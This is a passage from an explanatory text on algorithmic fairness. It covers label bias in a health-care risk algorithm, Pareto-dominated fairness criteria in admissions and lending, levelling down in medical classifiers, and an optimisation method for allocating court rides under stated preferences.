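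The algorithm's designers had used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to care that affect poor patients even when they have insurance, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how much care Black patients need. Researchers call this label bias, a mismatch between the outcome recorded in the data and the outcome one cares about.

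To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could achieve this in practice, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors would only know about later. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same kind of data, still without race, and changed only the outcome that each model predicted.

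| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital that switched from predicting patients' costs to predicting their illness would nearly double the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group. That high-risk group would account for somewhat less of the hospital's spending and more of its patients' illness.

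Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

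Label bias is a serious difficulty for anyone who judges algorithms by their outcomes. A hospital that measures success by counting high-cost patients will prefer the algorithm that predicts cost, and it won't be able to detect the harm from its own figures. Fairness criteria that rely on the same figures have the same problem. In the reanalysis, the hospital missed a smaller share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost white patients, so an auditor who compared those rates might have concluded that white patients needed more places. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' actual health.

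Even health may be the wrong outcome to predict, because the sickest patients may not benefit most from the programme. Corbett-Davies and colleagues roughly estimated how much each patient would benefit from enrolling and found almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of chronic conditions. They also argue that drug arrests are a poor measure of crime, because the police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences than white people who commit the same ones. For violent crime, the racial mix of people arrested is close to what victims report, so a court can reduce label bias by predicting only violent offences.

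### The Pareto frontier

People who disagree about what matters most can still agree that some policies are bad. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which an admissions committee can admit a quarter of one million college applicants. The committee sees each applicant's race and test score. One racial group, the target group, has had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers both its preparation for college and its scores. Everyone on the committee wants a well-prepared class, measured by the students' estimated chances of graduating, and more students from the target group. They disagree about how much of one goal to give up for the other.

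If a different policy would produce a better-prepared class and admit more of the target group, no one on the committee has a reason to keep the current one. The current policy is strongly Pareto dominated, which means another feasible policy is better by every preference under consideration. In the care programme, requiring equal false negative rates led to a policy that was dominated for anyone who wanted to reach more high-cost patients and more Black patients.

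The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible policies that cannot be improved on one goal without loss on another. Committee members can reasonably argue about which policy on the frontier to choose, but they should all reject anything below it.

The researchers then worked out which policies would satisfy each of five causal fairness criteria. None of those policies was on the frontier, so for each one the committee could have chosen another that admitted a class both more diverse and better prepared. The applicants and the equations behind them are invented, so the simulation can't show how much a real college would lose.

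### Fairness and what would have happened

The five criteria are called causal because they depend on what would have happened if something had been different.

- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that each applicant would have had the same chance of admission if they had belonged to another race. Anything that race affects, such as their schooling and test score, may change too.
- **Path-specific fairness** removes only some of the effects of race. For example, a college might decide that race should not affect admission through unequal access to test coaching, but allow it to have an effect through how well prepared a student really is.
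- **Counterfactual equalized odds** divides applicants into those who would graduate if admitted and those who would not. The college must admit the same share of each racial group among the future graduates, and the same share of each group among the rest.
- **Principal fairness** is similar, but also takes into account whether applicants would graduate from another college if this one rejected them.
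- **Counterfactual predictive parity** concerns the rejected applicants. The share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in each group.

Colleges can only estimate these things, because no one sees what happens to the same person both with and without a place. It is also unclear what it would mean to change someone's race while keeping them the same person. Some researchers avoid this problem by changing only what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

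### How a fairness criterion can force a lottery

In the simulation, the only way to satisfy path-specific fairness is to give every applicant the same chance of admission. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a version of the criterion that applies to every combination of race and test score.

Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission are white applicants with high scores, who have a 90% chance. If they had been Black, some would still have had high scores and others low ones. The criterion requires that their average chance would still have been 90%. Since no one has more than a 90% chance, the average can be that high only if Black applicants have a 90% chance at every score. White applicants with low scores would therefore also have had a 90% chance if they had been Black, so the criterion requires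 them to have a 90% chance now. Everyone must therefore have the same chance, which is 25% if the college has places for a quarter of them.

This argument assumes that a change of race could lead to any test score. If a change of race instead lowered every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, the college could meet the criterion by using two cut-offs 50 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform effect is unlikely. They also show that if the college knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

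Ordinary error-rate parity can also force a college to ignore its data. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) analyses a case where the information about one group is perfect and the information about the other contains errors. Suppose a college receives a report on whether each applicant would graduate but doesn't know the applicant's group. It admits a share p of applicants with good reports and a share q of those with bad ones. In the group with perfect reports, it admits a share p of future graduates. If 10% of reports on the other group are wrong, it admits 0.9p + 0.1q of that group's future graduates. Error-rate parity requires these shares to be equal, which is possible only if p = q, so the college must ignore the reports.

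### Why so many policies are dominated

Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved that the simulation's result is typical, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues presented a broader version of the theorem in 2023. The theorem covers people who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, even if they disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups. It assumes that applicants' value to the college varies continuously, so large numbers of them are never exactly tied.

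Under these conditions and some technical ones, any feasible policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every population, in the same sense of "almost every" as in the theorem on individual decisions. A related result covers the ordinary rule that false positive and false negative rates must both be equal across groups. This proof does not cover the strict form of counterfactual fairness, which compares applicants with the same race and score, but the lottery argument does.

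Every policy on the frontier admits the strongest applicants within each group. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker student with a stronger one from the same group and have a better-prepared class that was just as diverse. With two groups, the committee therefore chooses only two cut-offs, one for each group. But under counterfactual equalized odds, it must fill its places, admit the same share of future graduates from each group, and admit the same share of everyone else from each group. Two cut-offs can satisfy all three conditions only by coincidence.

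In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants to a college with 500 places. Applicants' chances of graduating range evenly from 20% to 100% in group A and from 0% to 80% in group B. Unless the college admits everyone or no one, the only cut-offs that make both rates equal across the groups are about 57% for group A and 43% for group B. These cut-offs would admit 1,000 people, twice the number of places.

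To satisfy the criterion with 500 places, the college can't simply admit the strongest applicants in each group. Of the policies that satisfy it, the one that produces the most graduates admits 279 people from group A and 221 from group B. The strongest 279 applicants in group A would include about 248 future graduates, but the criterion allows only 236, so the college must reject some of these applicants and admit weaker ones from the same group.

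| Policy | Admitted from group B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that meets the criterion | 221 | 394 |
| Cut-offs of 78% for A and 62% for B | 221 | 405 |
| Cut-offs of 79% for A and 61% for B | 231 | 403 |

If the college drops the criterion and admits the strongest applicants in each group, it gains 11 graduates without changing how many students come from either group. It can then give ten of group A's places to group B and lose only about two graduates. The resulting class has more graduates and more students from group B than any class that satisfies the criterion and has at least 394 graduates.

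The difference is small in this example, and the theorem does not establish how large it will be in practice. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) argues that causal fairness and useful decisions are almost always in conflict, but also cites work by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani that found the trade-offs negligible in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations of methods that adjust a model's decisions to make them fairer. The results varied with the data and the measure of fairness. On data about students, targeting one model's gap in error rates reduced it by 64%, but targeting its gap in selection rates reduced that gap by only 9%. On medical data, the corresponding reductions for another model were 12% and 81%. Very small groups can also distort these measures. For one COMPAS model, the gap in error rates was 1.0, the largest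 possible, but fell to 0.296 when the researchers left out the smallest groups.

### Criteria that the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to demographic parity or equal false positive rates, or, in general, to counterfactual predictive parity. With two groups, each of these criteria adds one condition to the requirement to fill the available places, and two cut-offs can usually satisfy two conditions. In the invented example, demographic parity means admitting 250 people from each group, with cut-offs of 80% and 60%. The college then expects 400 graduates, and no other policy offers both more graduates and more students from group B.

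But these criteria can lead to dominated policies, as demographic parity did in the care programme. Enrolling the highest scorers there already gave Black patients more than a proportional share of the places, so parity reduced the number of Black patients enrolled as well as the number of high-cost patients. In the college example, group B would get only 125 places if the college used a single cut-off. Parity doubles that number but means about 12 fewer students graduate, which a committee might well accept.

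Counterfactual predictive parity can also be dominated. Under a single cut-off, rejected applicants from a group with lower average graduation rates would usually graduate less often than other rejected applicants. To make the rates equal, the college must reject stronger applicants from that group, which makes the class less diverse and less prepared. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this always happens when the two groups' distributions belong to one common family and differ only in their averages.

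The theorem is narrower than the abstract of their 2023 paper may suggest, since the abstract describes both families of fairness criteria as typically leading to strongly dominated policies. Confusing counterfactual fairness with demographic parity would also make the theorem seem broader than it is. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects a claim that the two are equivalent, since an algorithm can easily satisfy demographic parity and violate counterfactual fairness.

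### Dominated by whose preferences?

Whether a policy is dominated depends on the preferences used to judge it, and the theorem's preferences place no value on the fairness criterion itself. A committee member might value admitting equal shares of future graduates from each group enough to accept nine fewer graduates and ten fewer students from group B. For that person, the policy that meets the criterion is not dominated. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), for example, argues that it matters morally whether the ratio of false positives to false negatives is the same for each group.

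*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) allows for such preferences by treating fairness as a goal in its own right. It derives the best policies for a decision-maker who may ignore fairness, require it partly, or require it fully. A policy that fully satisfies a criterion can then be on the frontier, because any alternative that performs better is less fair.

The theorem also assumes that the committee agrees on how to rank applicants within each group. Some members might think test scores underestimate students from poor schools, and so rank two applicants of the same race differently from their colleagues. Or the whole committee might agree on a bad measure, as hospitals did when they used cost to represent need. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) looks for unfairness in the utility function, the formula that scores each policy by how much its results are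 valued. If every member's formula has the same flaw, their agreement that one policy is better is weak evidence that it is fairer.

In the theorem, a policy is feasible if the college has enough places, even if the policy would be illegal. The better alternatives often use a different cut-off for each race. In 2023, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so an American college's policy may be dominated by one it can't lawfully adopt. The care programme does not have this problem, because the hospital enrolled more Black patients by using a single cut-off and a model that ignored race.

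Some researchers accept the theorem and propose other ways to pursue fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that none of the five causal criteria leads to a policy on the frontier. It proposes comparing a policy's effects with what would have happened in a baseline world, a standard that many policies on the frontier can meet. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) finds a similar problem in how developers train models. On three samples of employment data, adding a penalty for unfairness produced models that were dominated when judged by their predictive accuracy for each group. The paper instead uses fairness to choose among models whose predictions can't be improved for one group without making them worse for another.

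## What happens to people after the decisions are made?

A bank satisfies demographic parity if it approves loans for the same share of Black and white applicants. Over the next two years, some borrowers repay and find it easier to borrow again, while others default and find it harder. The bank has satisfied the criterion regardless of how many borrowers default. Error-rate parity does depend on who repays, but it doesn't measure how much a default harms the borrower.

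### Credit scores after a loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending does to borrowers' credit scores. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by G points and a default lowers it by L points, so the expected change is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is 225p − 150, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Applicants who are turned down keep the same score. A group's average score, including members without loans, can rise, stay the same or fall.

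If a bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, it expects a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Banks are usually stricter than borrowers would be, because a bank can lose the whole amount lent in a default but earns only the interest on a repaid loan. Liu and colleagues assume that every loan worth making for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a group's average score to decline. At worst the average stagnates, for example because the bank lends to no one in the group.

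But the profit-maximising bank also turns away applicants whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, who would gain on average from a loan. A fairness criterion can push the bank to lend to them, but it can also push the bank to lend to people who will probably default. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. They prove the same for equal false negative rates, which here means turning away the same share of the applicants who would have repaid in each group.

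### A group harmed by extra loans

In an invented example with the same score changes and profits, group A has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, and a loan raises their scores by an average of 52.5 points. Thirty have a 70% chance, and a loan raises their scores by an average of 7.5 points. The other 50 have a 40% chance, and a loan lowers their scores by an average of 60 points. Group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 have a 90% chance of repaying and 200 have a 40% chance.

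With no fairness criterion, the bank lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying, which is 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Group B is ten times as large, so the bank would lose more by turning away good customers there than by making bad loans in group A. It therefore lends to 80% of each group.

| Policy | Loans to group A | Change in group A's average score |
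|---|---|---|
| Highest profit, no criterion | 20 | +10.5 |
| Best for group A's average score | 50 | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −5.25 |

The first 30 extra loans help group A a little, but the next 30 harm it by much more than the first 30 helped. Once the bank makes 54 loans to the group, the group is worse off than with no fairness criterion. At 72 loans, its average score is lower than if the bank had made it no loans. Requiring equal false negative rates would harm group A even more, because the bank would have to make it about 85 loans to accept 90% of its future repayers, the same share as in group B.

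Demographic parity would help group A if the group were larger. With 500 applicants in the same proportions, lending to 80% of them would cost the bank too much, so it would lend to half of each group, and group A's average score would rise by 12.75 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their conditions, a criterion can improve a disadvantaged group's results when the group's share of the population is within a certain range, and can harm the group when its share is small enough.

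They also found no general rule about which criterion is safer. In some populations demographic parity causes a decline and equal false negative rates bring improvement, and in others the reverse happens. Equal false negative rates can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already accepts a larger share of that group's future repayers than of the other group's. This is possible when the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally.

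### Results on credit-score data

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the actual repayment rates of Black and white borrowers at each score. They assumed the score changes and the bank's profits. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equalising false negative rates did not lower it, and had about the same effect on Black borrowers as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, neither criterion caused a decline, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone.

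A bank's mistakes can strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If the bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends the group too little, so a criterion that increases lending helps the group in more situations than it would if the bank's estimates were accurate.

Liu and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the bank targets the outcome directly. It chooses the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the invented example, the bank would make 50 loans to group A and give up $15 in profit. This only works if the bank can predict how loans affect scores. The average can also rise while the people who default end up worse off. And a loan that pays for urgent medical treatment may be worth a lower score.

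### When fairer lending pays off later

A fairer policy can eventually benefit the bank too. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended the lending model to cover applicants who return with their new scores. On average, the bank loses nothing by accepting an applicant at its break-even point. It gains a better customer if the applicant repays, and it can refuse the next application if the applicant defaults. So if repayment raises scores, lending to applicants slightly below the break-even point costs the bank little now and earns it more later.

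They tested this on the same kind of credit-score data with 500,000 simulated applicants. The bank chose its policy by giving fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and its own losses the remaining weight. In one version, fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of whichever group the bank refused most often, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19 was dominated, meaning that some fairer policy was at least as good for both the bank and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to about 580, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. When repayment added 150 points instead of 75, the corresponding weight rose to about 0.27.

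The bank did not gain when fairness was defined as closing the gap in refusal rates. Under that definition, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 when fairness had a weight near 0.4, and turned away good customers. Its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

In these simulations, each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed no change. With this penalty, a loan is better for an applicant's score than a refusal once the chance of repayment is above 44%, so the assumption makes generous lending look better for borrowers.

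Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the bank's results can improve because borrowers are doing worse. In an extreme case, they let defaults lower scores but gave no reward for repayment. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, many defaulted and their chances of repaying another loan fell. The bank appeared to improve if it measured its success by accuracy, because more of its later refusals were correct, but not if it counted only the gains and losses on its loans.

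Demographic parity can help over time in other settings. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 labour-market model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which requiring parity in temporary jobs leads to a fair long-run result in permanent ones.

### Stricter criteria that help no one

Hu and Chen later found, in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), that tightening a parity requirement can leave every group worse off. They studied a common type of classifier that draws a straight boundary through the data and accepts everyone on one side. The developer sets a limit on the disparity between two groups and looks for the best classifier within it. Hu and Chen measured each group's welfare by the share of its members the classifier accepts.

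Tightening the tolerance shifts the boundary and makes the classifier fit the data less well. A small shift may not change the decision for any applicant. In that case, the developer has accepted a worse fit for a better score on the fairness measure, without benefiting any applicant.

A larger shift in the boundary changes the decision about at least one person. If a previously accepted person is now rejected, that person's group loses an acceptance and the other group gains nothing. The classifier doesn't have to accept someone else instead, because the number of places isn't fixed. If tightening the tolerance causes only rejections like this, and they occur in both groups, both groups and the developer end up worse off.

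This can happen only if the parity requirement affects the classifier and the tolerance tightens enough to change decisions. Even then, the next change may be a new acceptance. In US census data, with men and women as the groups, acceptances went up and down as the tolerance tightened, and some of the stricter classifiers were dominated by looser ones. Hu and Chen conclude that a developer who always prefers the stricter classifier will sometimes make a choice that benefits nobody.

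Hu and Chen count every acceptance as a benefit when they measure welfare. In the lending model, a person with a 40% chance of repaying is better off without the loan, so some of what they count as losses could be gains.

### Levelling down

Equality between groups can come from improving results for the worse-served group or from worsening them for the better-served one. Philosophers call the second levelling down. For example, making a medical test less accurate for white patients can narrow a gap in accuracy without making the test more accurate for Black patients. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods often level down, and they object when one group's loss does nothing to help the other.

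Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it identifies 80% of the white patients who will develop the disease and 60% of the Black patients who will. Developers could raise the lower figure to 70% by flagging more Black patients whose results are uncertain, though this would also cause some false alarms. If raising it further would cause too many false alarms, they could still make the two rates equal by lowering the figure for white patients to 70%. That change would make the system miss 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

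Fairness methods tend to do this because developers usually want the most accurate classifier that satisfies the criterion. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have some uncertain predictions. Changing a few in each group, in opposite directions, therefore reduces accuracy less than closing the whole gap by changing higher-confidence predictions in one group.

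Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small modifications. In each case they report, the gap between groups closed partly because the better-served group did worse. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't prove the loss was avoidable.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods for making diagnostic software fairer, using two collections of chest X-rays. The methods that equalised performance across groups did so by making it worse for every group. This is more serious than the imaginary cancer example, where Black patients at least gained from the first change.

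A developer who reports only the gap between groups can miss this kind of harm. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that replacing some of a classifier's predictions with coin tosses would reduce the gap. For example, if a classifier is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, using a coin toss for half of the patients in each group lowers these figures to 70% and 65%. This halves the gap, but both groups get worse diagnoses. The paper recommends reporting each group's performance as well as the gap.

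### Raising the worst-off group

Defenders of fairness methods can reply that developers don't have to aim for equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves propose minimum rates. A hospital might require its system to identify at least 70% of future cancers in every group, which would not require lowering the 80% rate for white patients. *OxEnsemble* (2025) also favours minimum rates for medical imaging, because levelling down can lead to patients' deaths. A related approach, called minimax fairness, makes results for the worst-served group as good as possible.

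These methods avoid rewarding a developer for harming the better-served group, but they may not help the worst-served group much. In Zhang's comparison, methods designed to improve the worst group's results did no better than balancing the training data. The study recommends finding out, where possible, how the data became biased. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes an alternative that aims to reduce the worst disparities among subgroups defined by several demographic traits.

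Minimum rates can also lead to unnecessary tests, because a hospital can always find more cases by flagging more people, including many who don't need further testing. In diabetes screening, a minimum rate could lead to the same unnecessary tests for white patients as equal false negative rates did. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary tests are acceptable for each case found.

### When people respond to the algorithm

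Many decisions also affect how people behave beforehand. A business that expects an audit may keep more honest accounts. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an algorithm will later judge them from imperfect evidence.

Let T be the chance that a person who complies gets a favourable decision, F the chance that a person who does not comply gets one, and r the value of the favourable decision, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. A person complies if the cost of doing so is no more than

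r × (T − F).

This gives error rates a meaning they lacked in the diabetes example, where patients could not change their results by responding to the test. If T and F are closer together for one group, its members have less to gain by complying. Penn and Patty cite a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues in which the evidence is equally informative about every group. In that model, the algorithm that produces the most compliance also has equal error rates across groups, so a designer who cared only about maximizing compliance would also satisfy error-rate parity.

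The impossibility results hold when groups have different base rates. In Penn and Patty's model, the base rate is the share of people who comply, which an agency can change by adjusting the stakes. Penn and Patty prove that the agency can always achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. The agency first equalises the error rates, randomising some decisions if necessary, and then sets the stakes for each group so that equal shares comply.

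In one of their examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. People with a negative cost would comply anyway. Suppose T is 80% and F is 30% for both groups. If the stakes are 2 for everyone, people comply when their cost is below 1, which is 84% of group X and 50% of group Y. Among people with favourable decisions, 93% of those in group X and 73% of those in group Y have complied, so predictive parity fails. Raising the stakes for group Y to 4 brings its compliance up to 84%, and both criteria hold.

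The same favourable decision is now worth twice as much to a member of group Y. Members of group Y receive twice as much money if the decision is a benefit payment, or pay twice the fine if the stakes come from a fine for an unfavourable decision. The agency could also equalise compliance by keeping group Y's stakes at 2 and cutting group X's to zero. Half of each group would then comply, which is another form of levelling down.

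Equal compliance rates require unequal stakes when complying is harder for one group across the whole range of costs, as in this example. If the two groups' cost distributions cross at a positive cost, the agency can set the same stakes for both groups and have equal shares comply. If they cross only at a negative cost, equal stakes would equalize compliance only by discouraging it.

Penn and Patty therefore leave the original theorems intact and change one of the conditions those theorems depend on. The method can work for taxes or safety rules, where people can still choose whether to comply, but it can't change a defendant's criminal record or a patient's existing disease.

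## How is a decision policy computed from stated preferences?

An agency that wants to judge its policies by their outcomes must decide how much it values each outcome, then find the policy that does best by that standard. *Learning to Be Fair*, by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, offers a method for the second step, taking the agency's preferences as given. The method can also estimate the effects of an untried programme.

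### Rides to court in Santa Clara County

The public defender's office of Santa Clara County, California, represents tens of thousands of people a year who can't afford a lawyer. Its Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white clients. The researchers used the office's records to work out who would get a free ride to court under a hypothetical programme.

The records covered 65,193 court dates between January 2017 and December 2023, each a client's first after the hearing where the court presents the charges. The researchers used the dates through 2020 to build a model of each client's chance of appearing without help. The model used the client's age, race or ethnicity, record of appearing in the previous two years and distance from the courthouse, the seriousness of the charge, and the day and month of the hearing. The researchers applied it to clients with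 later court dates and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile in each direction.

An office that cares only about appearances would calculate, for each client,

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride,

and give rides to the clients with the highest figures until the money ran out. With an annual budget of $50,000, it would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, counting clients who get no ride. The ranking favours short, cheap rides, and white clients more often need one.

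The calculation assumes that everyone who gets a ride appears in court. The gain from a ride is then the client's risk of missing court without one, so the office ranks clients by risk per dollar. If rides work better for some clients than for others, the spending gap could be larger or smaller than calculated.

### Writing the preferences down

If the office also dislikes the gap in spending, it needs a utility function that covers both concerns. Let x be everything on a client's file, including the groups the client belongs to. Let d be the decision, with d = 1 for a ride and d = 0 for none, and let y be 1 if the client appears. A policy, written π, gives the probability of a ride for every possible x. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues score it as

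U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ_g × |E_g[f] − E[f]|.

E is the average over all clients under the policy, E_g is the average within group g, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

The first term, r, is the value of what happens to one client. An office that cares only about appearances sets r = y. The paper also gives a richer example,

r = (d + k × y) × (1 + m × F),

where F is 1 for people who often encounter the police. These people are more likely to go to jail over an open warrant, so getting them to court matters more. If k is 10 and m is 0.5, an appearance without a ride is worth 10 for most clients and 15 for those who often meet the police. A ride is worth something even to a client who would have appeared anyway, because d counts separately from y.

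The function f is the quantity the office wants to equalise. The second term penalises unequal spending if f is the money spent on a client, and unequal appearance rates if f is y. The vertical bars mean that the penalty depends on the size of the difference between a group's average and the overall average, not its direction.

The weight λ_g sets how much average value per client the office would give up to bring group g one unit closer to the overall average. A weight of zero means the office does not mind the difference. Each group can have its own weight, the groups can overlap (a client has both a race and a sex), and the office can add penalties for other kinds of disparity.

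Finally, the policy has to be affordable. If c is the cost of the decision for a client and b is the budget per client, the office needs

E[c] ≤ b.

To choose the weights, the researchers suggest showing people the expected results of several policies and finding the weights that best match their choices. They tested the first step in a survey about rides to court.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 clients live near the courthouse and 100 live far away. A ride raises any client's chance of appearing from 75% to 100%, adding 0.25 expected appearances. Each ride costs $10 for a client who lives near and $20 for one who lives far away, and the budget is $1,000.

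| Policy | Rides | Added appearances | Spending per head, near and far |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the near group | 100 | 25 | $10 and $0 |
| Equal spending | 75 | 18.75 | $5 and $5 |
| All on the far group | 50 | 12.5 | $0 and $10 |

Average spending is $5 per client under every policy. If the office spends everything on the near group, each group is $5 away from that average, and the two differences add up to $10, the gap between the groups. Let W be the number of appearances the office would give up to narrow the gap by $1. The first policy then scores 25 − 10W and equal spending scores 18.75, so equal spending is better once W passes 0.625. Spending everything on the far group scores 12.5 − 10W and is never best. (The formula uses averages per client, so the corresponding λ is 0.625 divided by 200, or about 0.0031.)

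The best policy jumps from one extreme to equal spending because every dollar moved has the same effect. Moving a dollar from the near group to the far group loses 0.0125 appearances and narrows the gap by two cents. If the first dollar is worth moving, so is every other dollar until spending is equal.

A strict rule of equal spending is the case where the weight is very large. An office with W = 1 would also choose equal spending here, but not if rides for the far group cost $200 each. Equal spending would then add only about 13 appearances, and the office would spend everything on the near group. A strict rule would still require equal spending.

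Intermediate answers appear when clients in the same group live at different distances. Suppose 20 of the far clients live close enough for a $12.50 ride and the other 80 need a $25 ride. The office can then close part of the gap cheaply with the $12.50 rides.

| W, in appearances per dollar of gap | Spending on the far group | Added appearances | Gap per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | $0 | 25 | $10 |
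| 0.25 to 0.75 | $250 | 23.75 | $5 |
| Above 0.75 | $500 | 20 | $0 |

The first $250 pays for the 20 cheaper rides and halves the gap, but results in 1.25 fewer appearances. Closing the other half of the gap reduces appearances by three times as much, because the office must then pay for $25 rides. With many different distances, the best policy shifts towards equal spending in small steps as the weight rises.

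Chohlas-Wood and colleagues drew the resulting Pareto frontier for an invented population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, in which Black clients live farther away on average. The policy with the most appearances, the one with equal spending and the one with equal false negative rates were at different points on the frontier. Each is therefore best under some set of preferences, but an office that adopts one of them as a rule will get the policy that suits its own preferences only by luck. A similar example in their preprint includes an office that hands out rides at random. That office also achieves parity, but it falls below the frontier because many rides go to people who gain little from them.

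### Finding the best policy by computer

An analyst can try every way of dividing the budget when there are two groups and one kind of help, but there are too many combinations when there are many kinds of client, several kinds of help and overlapping groups. The researchers therefore turn the problem into a linear program, a problem in which everything to be maximised or limited is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Free software solves such problems quickly.

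The unknowns are the policy's probabilities, one for each combination of client type and action. The probabilities for each client type must add up to 1. The budget and the average of r are weighted sums of these probabilities, but the penalty is not, because it contains an absolute value.

To remove the absolute value, the researchers add an unknown, w, for each group. They require w to be at least as large as both the group's difference from the average and the negative of that difference, and they subtract λ × w from the score. A larger w than necessary would lower the score, so in the best solution w equals the size of the difference.

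In the first worked example, let n be the share of the near group who get a ride and m the share of the far group. Spending per head is 10n in the near group, 20m in the far group and 5n + 10m overall. The whole problem is to maximise

0.125n + 0.125m − λ(w₁ + w₂)

subject to

5n + 10m ≤ 5,

−w₁ ≤ 5n − 10m ≤ w₁,

−w₂ ≤ 10m − 5n ≤ w₂,

with n and m between 0 and 1. For small λ the solution is n = 1 and m = 0, which means that everyone in the near group gets a ride. Once λ passes 0.0031 it is n = 0.5 and m = 0.25, which is equal spending.

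On an ordinary computer, problems with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions took one or two seconds to solve. The speed depends on the form of the penalty, and a penalty that grew with the square of the gap would make the problem harder, though still manageable. If the office could have any preferences, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The preprint proves this using a case where each client has a number and the office cares only whether the numbers of the clients it selects add up to exactly zero. No real office would have this preference, but the proof shows that the method needs some limit on what people can prefer.

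### What the best policies look like

When the only choice is whether to give someone a ride, the groups don't overlap, and the penalty is on spending, the best policy is to rank the clients in each group by gain per dollar and give rides to everyone above a cut-off. The cut-off may differ between groups. As with the college's cut-offs, this policy is best because whatever share of the budget a group gets, the office achieves the most by spending it on the group's clients with the highest gain per dollar.

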